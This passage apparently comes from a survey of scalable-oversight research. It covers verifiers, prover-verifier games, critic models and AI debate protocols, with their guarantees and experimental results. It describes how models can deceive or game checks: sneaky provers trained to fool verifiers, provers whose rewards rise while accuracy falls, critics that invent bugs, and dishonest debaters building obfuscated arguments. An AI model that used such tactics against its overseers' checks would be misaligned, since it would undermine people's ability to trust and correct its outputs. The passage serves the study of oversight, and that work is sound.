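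The check also flags many right answers. Qwen3-30B got only 38% of its answers wrong without checks, but more than half of its answers contained an equation that failed. Even if the check flagged 72% of the wrong answers, the highest share for any of the models, it must have flagged about two in five of the right ones. Some equations hold only under assumptions that the problem states and the check ignores, and a model may also correct a slip a few lines later. A verifier that rejected every flagged answer would therefore have poor completeness. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts another look, and the corrected models wrote only 6% to 7% more text.

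### Prover-verifier games

Labels and equation checks work on whatever the model writes, but a developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. One reason to do so is that training for correct answers alone can make solutions harder to check. When Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to grade-school mathematics problems, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. The answers were still mostly right, but people with 45 seconds per solution had more trouble telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

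Their remedy builds on the prover-verifier game, which Anil, Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It has three roles:

- The **verifier**, a much smaller model, scores solutions and learns to give right ones higher scores than wrong ones.
- The **helpful prover** earns a reward for right solutions that get a high score.
- The **sneaky prover** earns a reward for wrong solutions that get a high score.

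A single large model plays both provers, and an instruction in each prompt assigns its role. In the first round, the researchers train a verifier on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions, and then train the provers against it. In the next round, they train a new verifier from the same starting point and add the previous provers' solutions to its examples. The new verifier therefore trains on the tricks that worked in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find subtler ones.

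In the version of the reward that worked best, the researchers compare each solution's score with the average for other solutions to the same problem. A solution below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gets the difference between its score and the average, as a positive reward if it suits the prover's role and a negative one if it does not. For example, a right solution that scores 0.8 above the average gets 0.8 if the helpful prover wrote it and −0.8 if the sneaky prover did.

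Another version prioritised the prover's role by giving a fixed penalty to every solution that did not match it, but this worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. Such a verifier would do well in tests against the same provers but fail on wrong solutions written in the helpful prover's style.

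Kirchner and colleagues consider an idealised version of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers choose their best responses from all possible strategies. They prove that if this game has an equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right and always accepted, and no wrong solution passes. Real networks cannot follow every possible strategy, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Soundness for the trained models is also defined more weakly than in an interactive proof, since it covers only provers from the same family of models, not every possible prover.

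In practice the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers attacked the verifier from each round with newly trained sneaky provers, which needed more and more training to succeed. The results depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used for its initial training. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed. With a thousandth, some attacks still succeeded until the fourth round, and with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not get more robust from round to round either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could then predict its mistakes.

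The wrong solutions also changed between rounds. In the opening round, a sneaky solution about three exams made three errors: it added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. The paint calculation, which has a single false division, comes from a later round.

In the main human test, 75 people judged solutions, half of them correct, within 45 seconds each, for a total of almost 16,000 judgments. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, whose style came from human-written mathematics, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance, as well as problems on which the model was always right or always wrong, so the results describe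 attentive readers and problems of moderate difficulty.

The sneaky prover's later solutions may also deceive people better, but this is less certain. In a pilot study, people caught fewer of them with each round. But only ten people took part, over a month, and all of them saw the early rounds first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge.

The training also made the model less accurate than it could have been, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for right answers. At those rates, the more readable model gets about 400 of 1,000 problems wrong and the other gets 200 wrong. Readers will therefore accept fewer wrong solutions from the more readable model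 only if they accept its wrong solutions at less than half the rate they accept the other model's. That may well happen if the other model's solutions are almost unintelligible.

### A separate translator

The loss may arise because the model in the original game uses the same text to work out its answer and to persuade the verifier. Writing in a style that suits a small verifier may make it harder to find a solution. Kirchner and colleagues themselves suggested splitting these tasks between two models.

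Kim and Lee did this in February 2026. They first train a solver only for right answers and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the same final answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Right answers |
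|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call such a translator "faithful", meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's. The translation is unfaithful in the usual sense by design, because it replaces the reasoning that led to the answer with a different text.

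The comparison with the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit. The prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee mention as another possible cause of its low accuracy. The models were also small and old, with Llama 2 as solver and translator. Most importantly, Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to judge. They report that the texts became shorter and better structured, which is a reason to run such a test.

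The solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator has to write up those answers too. Its training penalises it when the write-up of a wrong answer scores well with the verifier, which ideally makes the error easy to see. But a translator that writes clear, orderly prose could also make a bad solution look better than it did before.

Leaving the solver's own reasoning alone may help monitoring. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on a chain of thought to look good may teach a model to hide its intentions. With a translator, that pressure applies to a separate text.

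### Do justifications help readers find errors?

Zhu and colleagues set out in April 2026 to measure whether the justifications of existing models help a reader to tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this property error verifiability. A reader, whom they call a rater, first judges each answer without the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, and a good justification has a different job in each:

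| The answer is | Verdict without the justification | What the justification should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Expose the error |
| Wrong | Reject | Leave the rejection in place |
| Right | Reject | Show that the answer is right |
| Right | Accept | Leave the acceptance in place |

The measure is the share of correct verdicts with the justification, calculated for each of the four groups and then averaged. Averaging this way keeps a rater who accepts every answer from scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, this rater's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. But the rater scores 0 in both groups of wrong answers and 1 in both groups of right ones, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

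In a small human study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgments out of 152, too small to show that justifications do harm. The result suggests that justifications added little for people who could work out the problem themselves. They helped language models that had to give a verdict without reasoning much more, raising their accuracy from 55% to 85%.

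Zhu and colleagues then used language models as raters to compare seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores for error verifiability, mainly because of their wrong answers. This may be partly a selection effect, since a strong model gets the easy problems right and its remaining errors are on harder problems, where any rater would struggle.

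Selection is a less convincing explanation for one result, which compares two stages of a single model's training. The researchers looked at wrong answers to grade-school problems that raters had accepted when they saw no justification. With justifications from an early version of the model Tulu 3.1, the raters caught 71.7% of these errors. With justifications from a later version, trained further on preferences between pairs of answers, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the further training makes all answers more fluent, including the wrong ones, and so removes clues to the errors.

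Rewriting the justifications in simpler or more orderly language did not reliably help. On grade-school mathematics, all three styles the researchers tried lowered every model's score. Making the model sound unsure when its internal confidence was low did not help either, because that confidence is often a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the low-confidence ones.

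New information did raise scores. For mathematics, a program compared each solution with other solutions by the same model and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The second method relies on the stronger model to have the facts right, so the problem becomes whether to trust that model.

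### Critics

A model acts as a critic when it marks false claims in someone else's answer. A verifier may be able to confirm a flaw once someone points it out, even if the verifier could never have found it alone.

In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on human-written critiques to criticise summaries of short texts. Readers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries in which people had planted misleading statements. But the models could sometimes identify a poor answer without producing a critique that explained why it was poor, so they appeared to detect some flaws that they did not express.

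Two years later McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To train their critic, CriticGPT, they asked programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had discovered it. The researchers therefore knew which bugs a good critique should find. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases, and CriticGPT caught more bugs than the reviewers did.

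The critic also invented bugs. A person who trusts such a critique may reject good code or try to fix code that already works. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The person is still a real check, but becomes less useful as the code gets harder for people to understand.

To judge a critic, researchers need to check whether it names the right flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions whose errors experts had marked, from medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. They asked models whether each solution was flawed, then compared the flaw the model named with the one the experts had marked. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the flaws.

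The hardest arguments to check were those that reached the right verdict on a piece of code for a wrong reason. The best model identified the fault in only 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. Some of the difficulty comes from the test, because experts often disagree about how to describe an error. But Recchia and colleagues also found that both models and people overlooked subtle mistakes when the conclusion was correct. A verifier that knows or suspects the right answer tends to find flaws in arguments against it and miss flaws in arguments for it. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

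### Checking the critique

If critics invent flaws, their criticisms need checking too. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built such a check into the training of a model for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Their verifier reads a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, lists its flaws and scores it 0, ½ or 1. At first they rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, but it could give a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that did not exist.

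They therefore added a second check that grades the critique on whether the flaws it describes are really in the proof and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward depends on both its score and the quality of its critique. The critiques' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

Grading a critique is easier than writing one, because the grader knows where to look. The second check can therefore catch an invented flaw quite reliably, but a flaw that the critique leaves out is still just as hard to find. DeepSeek dealt with missed flaws by running the verifier many times on the same proof. If several critiques gave the proof a low score and the second check confirmed them, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine flaw, the proof counted as correct. But if the verifier never notices a certain kind of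 flaw, a proof can contain that flaw even when every run reports none.

### Training against a verifier that can be fooled

DeepSeek then used its verifier to train the prover, as developers commonly do. A verifier that makes few mistakes on ordinary solutions can still work poorly in training, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, and a wrong solution that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a right one. Kirchner and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded a prover only for the scores the verifier gave it. Those scores kept rising while the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

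Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied a seemingly simple case, in which the verifier only compares a model's final answer with a known right one. Programs with fixed rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, mostly because the model had written them in an unexpected form. A program may reject "180 minutes", for example, when the known answer is "3 hours". False rejections became more common with stronger models and harder questions, and one widely used program accepted only 47% of the right answers to a set of general science questions.

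A language model can recognise many of these equivalent answers. When Huang and colleagues let a small model review the answers that the rules had rejected, the prover they trained averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, up from 55.0% with the rules alone. They then trained the same small model to verify answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but the prover trained with this verifier averaged only 55.6%.

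Some of the specially trained verifiers were easier to exploit than the general models they came from. The prover's rewards rose without a matching improvement in the grades a stronger model gave the same answers. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples measures a verifier's average performance on answers that weren't chosen to fool it. During training, however, the prover keeps producing new answers and moves towards those the verifier gets wrong, so even a rare weakness can come to affect most of the answers.

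Verifiers that gave a verdict without first writing out any reasoning resisted attacks much better in these experiments, and a training run with one of them showed no sign of exploitation. The prover-verifier game instead adds successful deceptions to the next verifier's training. Both results cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. Kirchner and colleagues describe their tests as far from complete, and know of no simple way to show that a trained verifier would withstand every sneaky prover, even within one family of models.

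## The rules of debate and what they guarantee

A verifier in the prover-verifier game has to find the flaw in a sneaky prover's argument by itself. Debate adds a second model, which wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. The verifier, or judge, then only has to decide the point on which the two models still disagree.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic rules:

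1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. If Alice gave up on Alaska and proposed Hawaii instead, she should lose, because Bob had already offered something better than her first answer.

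This rule would be harsh in ordinary conversation, where changing one's mind is often sensible, but it keeps the debate on a single line of argument. For the same reason, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since each chooses its own answer. A debater may also abstain, in effect, by arguing that nobody can settle the question within the limit, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this argument if it succeeds. If pleading ignorance always won, debate would be useless, but developers would notice. They might not notice when a debater gives a confident answer but should have admitted ignorance.

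Multi-agent debate is a different technique, despite its similar name. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree. No copy is rewarded for proving another wrong, so if most of them share a misconception, the discussion may settle on it. The two debaters in Irving and colleagues' game are also often copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong but means they may share blind spots. However, a debater that sees a flaw in the other's argument is rewarded for pointing it out.

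Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models. After training, a developer can stop the debate once the models have stated their answers. The answer a user gets is then unchecked, so its reliability depends entirely on how well the training worked. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a system that keeps the debate running when people use the model, but without a human judge. The system accepts the first model's output unless the second model points out a flaw.

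### The argument for debate

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The reasoning behind it has five steps:

1. If a claim is false, the argument for it has a false part.
2. The opponent can find that part.
3. The judge can recognise it as false once the opponent has isolated it.
4. An honest debater therefore beats a dishonest one.
5. Training leads the models to play honestly.

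One objection is that a misleading argument may contain no false statement. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people in which the dishonest side could make a series of correct claims that together suggested something false. Their remedy was to let the debaters also argue about whether the claims together support the answer, so that the opponent can attack the misleading inference.

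Ambiguous wording causes a similar problem, because a debater can decide later what an earlier statement meant. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination in *Writeup* to deal with this. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the debate after that point, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning.

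Uncertain claims need a different remedy. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. Over 100 such statements, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points on the 98 true ones and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

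The judge may also not understand the isolated point. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in a field that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. A judge may be able to see that a conclusion follows from three agreed statements without knowing what the technical words in them mean. Alice can't keep changing her objection, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

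Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people can judge this way. People also tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a majority vote among several judges does not help if most of them share the belief.

Training may fail even if honest play is the best way to win. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies, because they no longer meet any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles but is not guaranteed to. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the original proposal for calling debate zero-sum without analysing it as a game. Irving and colleagues' mathematical result covers only perfect play, and they acknowledge that the behaviour of nearly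 perfect debaters is an open question.

### What a weak judge can decide

For their mathematical result, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If a model supplies a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second model can reply, the program can settle whether some move works against every possible reply, and each further exchange adds another layer of moves and replies to the questions it can settle.

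When the number of exchanges may also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir's single-prover proofs also cover this class, but they do not extend to tasks that depend on human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that two competing provers can overcome this limitation.

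Counting prime numbers shows how such a debate works. There are 25 primes between 1 and 100. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half, and so on:

| Range under dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
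| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95 to 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98 to 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98 to 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven choices, Alice has to claim that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 times 11. The judge has added a few pairs of numbers and tested one number. For the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits, 300 choices would be enough, although nobody could write them all out.

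The true count depends on all 100 numbers, yet the judge can learn from examining only one because Bob chose the path to it. If Alice's claim holds up where a capable opponent expected it to be weakest, that is evidence for the rest of her argument too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which the best first move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations. An amateur who watches two professionals play a game can't evaluate their moves, but can count the final score and learn something about which player is better.

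The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made up of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For about a million operations, the pointer takes 20 bits (zeros or ones), and the result and inputs take 3 more. The paper proves that, for everything debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the question. This result covers only the judge's reading. Alice's record may be enormous, and the debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power.

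### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could expose Alice's false count only because he could count primes himself and so tell which half of each range contained the error. Counting the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ takes roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, which is more than any computer could carry out. If Alice makes up a count for such a range, Bob may be unable to tell which half is wrong.

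Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is false but neither can locate the flaw. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and say that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without learning something that would help to find the factors. The dishonest debater can then split either range into smaller ones and make the same claim about each.

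Barnes and Christiano point out that this example is probably harmless in practice. The honest debater could argue that the proof behind the quick test is short enough that anyone could find a mistake if there were one, while a false claim about factors could go undetected even after a very long search. The judge could then give more weight to the absence of a known mistake in the honest argument.

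Barnes and Christiano were more worried by arguments from their own debates on physics questions, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string behaves. To defend a wrong answer, the dishonest debater finds and asserts a series of related statements, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. If ten such statements were independent, the chance that all were true would be about one in a thousand. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a falsehood that helps the dishonest side, but even the debater who wrote it may not know which statement is false.

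A dishonest argument of this kind looks much like an honest one to the judge. Both are long, and in both cases one debater says the argument is sound while the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. All the steps in the honest argument that the judge checks are correct, but so are nearly all the steps in the dishonest one. If one of 1,000 steps is false, 20 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding it.

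The problem matters most when an expert has learned something from experience and finds it hard to spell out. A doctor may be justifiably 90% confident in a diagnosis and still be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Such an argument may be so long and unfamiliar that the doctor could not reliably find mistakes in it. A model that has learned its own concepts from data could be in the same position.

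Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or would still hold with a few flaws in it. They think many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. Their evidence is a set of arguments constructed by a small group of people, and they did not measure how often such arguments succeed. They also found these arguments less clearly useful to a dishonest debater in free conversation, where there are easier ways to cause confusion.

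### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to demand an argument short enough to write out in full. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime would then have to list every possible factor and show that it fails, which is impossible. When an argument is short enough to write out, an honest opponent can check every step with about as much work as it took to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "doubly-efficient" debate because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

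In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice searches for studies, selects those that meet certain standards and analyses the results, writing down her reasons at every step. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, so Alice estimates what percentage of people would say it does, such as 75%. If Bob thinks an estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts that one question to a group of people. Alice wins if the percentage who say yes is close enough to her estimate, and otherwise Bob wins.

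If Bob does not object, the debate has to continue as if the study either had the flaw or did not. Alice must not make this choice herself, because she could choose the convenient outcome every time, and choices that are each plausible could together lead to an absurd result. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by having each debater pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and treat the study as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. The outcome is random as long as at least one debater is honest. For example, if Alice picks 0.60 and Bob picks 0.85, the sum is 1.45, which leaves 0.45, so the study counts as flawed.

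If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest side wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so completeness is 1 and soundness error is 0. If their answers vary, a right conclusion wins at least 60% of the time and a wrong one at most 40%. The judge can widen this gap by repeating the debate. A wrong conclusion would win a majority of 101 independent debates at most about 2% of the time.

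The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. The number depends on K, which limits how much the conclusion changes when people's answers change. If K is 1 and the chance of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of the final conclusion shifts by less than about one point. Even when K is 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgments to settle a disputed step. Constants in proofs of this kind are often much larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer judgments.

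The more basic limitation is that a complete argument has to exist in a form people could check. For example, a programmer who submits a large software change would have to explain how and why every part works, including the parts nobody disputes. A debate that focuses on the disputed parts avoids most of this work, but allows obfuscated arguments again.

### Estimates instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that examine only part of an argument, but give Bob an easier task. He no longer has to find a flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true:

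1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into smaller claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to these smaller claims.
4. Alice picks one whose probability she considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim.

Alice earns a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and larger errors earn her more. Suppose she divides a false claim into 100 smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns very little. Bob therefore wins when neither debater can find the flaw, whereas in the original game Alice would have avoided defeat.

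But Bob could give the same estimates if all 100 claims were true. He could then say that the whole argument is probably wrong, since a single false claim would ruin it, and Alice could still point only to errors of one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, so it rejects both arguments. An honest Alice needs an argument that depends less heavily on each part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability and measure it with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For an argument that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could mean that at least one step is always wrong. Suppose instead that a conclusion depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting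 studies would have to be wrong before the conclusion changed, so ρ is only 4.

Stability matters only for completeness. Bob can still win against an unstable false argument, but the protocol rejects some correct answers because the arguments for them are unstable. Mathematical proofs are an example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could prove such parts of an argument in Lean and use the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

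The guarantee against false answers is also weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It applies on average over a range of questions, so an individual wrong answer may still win. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the theorem describes a Stackelberg game, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then adapts. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. Training would have to find the strategy in some other way.

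Bob's work grows so quickly with the number of smaller claims that having ten at a time multiplies it by about a billion. The theorem also requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim and that her argument is stable. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, the theorem guarantees that she answers 95% of questions correctly only if each of these conditions fails on at most about one question in 25,600. Training might work under looser conditions, but the theorem would not cover it.

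An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. Together with Brown-Cohen, they then developed a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents this protocol, in which Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on how these answers combine into a conclusion, for example by majority. Bob, who makes no estimates, can then either show that a small number of errors would overturn the conclusion, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims at random and continue the debate there.

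Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers support a certain statistical assumption. Alice lists 66 of them, or two thirds, and claims that each one does. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one. When Alice lists two thirds of the papers, the chance is at least one in four for any number of papers, because her false claims must cover at least a sixth of all the papers.

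If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false statement would make her conclusion wrong. Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it by checking one paper at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, even if all 50 papers support the assumption. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a conclusion that depends on 50 uncertain human judgments all being right deserves little trust.

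To apply the same idea to other ways of combining claims, Bob gives each claim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. This smallest total is the argument's "fractional block sensitivity", the same quantity as ρ in the previous protocol. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is about 3.9. With 50, one error is enough, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If the total is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, which gives him at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one.

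A human may be unable to judge whether a whole paper is correct, so the debate usually continues. Alice divides the claim Bob picked into smaller ones, and he picks again. If ρ is 4, a lie at the top leads to a false claim on the first level with probability at least 1/4, and on the second with probability at least 1/16. After d levels the probability is at least 1/ρ^d. This is small, but Alice has to win every time the debate is repeated. The table assumes that ρ is at most 4 and that every claim divides into 99 smaller ones.

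| Levels | Chance of exposing a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | at least 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | at least 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | at least 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | about 9.5 billion |

Each debate uses one human judgment, so with three levels, 191 judgments replace almost a million. The number of debates still quadruples with each additional level. These figures assume that the judge is always right about the final claim. If the judge mistakenly rejected 1% of true final claims, independently each time, an honest Alice would win all 191 debates only about 15% of the time.

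The guarantee holds for every individual question and any strategy Alice might use. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. Alice wins every debate if she is honest, can answer the smaller claims and has a sufficiently stable argument. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, but here he can follow the same rules against every opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they have not trained any models with the protocol.

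Bob has much less to do than in the original game, where he had to find the false part himself. He now needs to understand only how the parts of the argument fit together. The procedure is close to a random audit and resembles the single-prover method that Chen, Kalai and Xi proposed for tasks in which changing a small fraction of the judgments does not change the result. Li and colleagues show that this robustness implies low sensitivity. Their own condition is broader in one respect, because Bob can check important claims more often than unimportant ones.

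### Why random checks cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only consult human judgment as a black box. Suppose again that Alice's conclusion depends on 50 papers, and that one of them, equally likely to be any of the 50, is false. Someone who checks ten papers has at most a 20% chance of finding it. Until they do, the false argument looks exactly like a true one, however they choose their questions.

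The same reasoning applies at each level when there are several. Suppose every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the lowest-level claims all concern different questions. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε on both true and false arguments then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, a ρ of 4 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 58. The protocol's 191 debates are about three times that.

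This limit is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge examines only a fixed number of steps, because Li and colleagues count every judgment that either Bob or the judge consults. The judge's work stays small because Bob has to go through the whole argument to find the step he disputes, predicting what people would say about each step.

A better protocol would therefore need a source of information besides random checks. Classical interactive proofs use a mathematical description of the computation, but nobody has such a description of human judgment. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob's own knowledge might help, since he can often solve the same problems as Alice, an ability their protocol does not use. They leave open how a protocol could use it without allowing obfuscated arguments again.

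## What experiments on debate have found

The guarantees for debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge gets the last small question right. Researchers have tried debate with real models and with judges who make mistakes. To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, they usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model.

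Debate matters most for judges who can't check an answer themselves, so researchers put the judge at a disadvantage. Some judges can't see a text the debaters can read, some know little about the subject, and some are weaker models with the same information as the debaters. Debate has helped much more reliably in some of these situations than in others. The results also depend on whether the debaters are ordinary models told to argue or models trained to win.

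### A text the judge cannot see

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns between people, which did not clearly improve human judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a passage that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate worked in this setup with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

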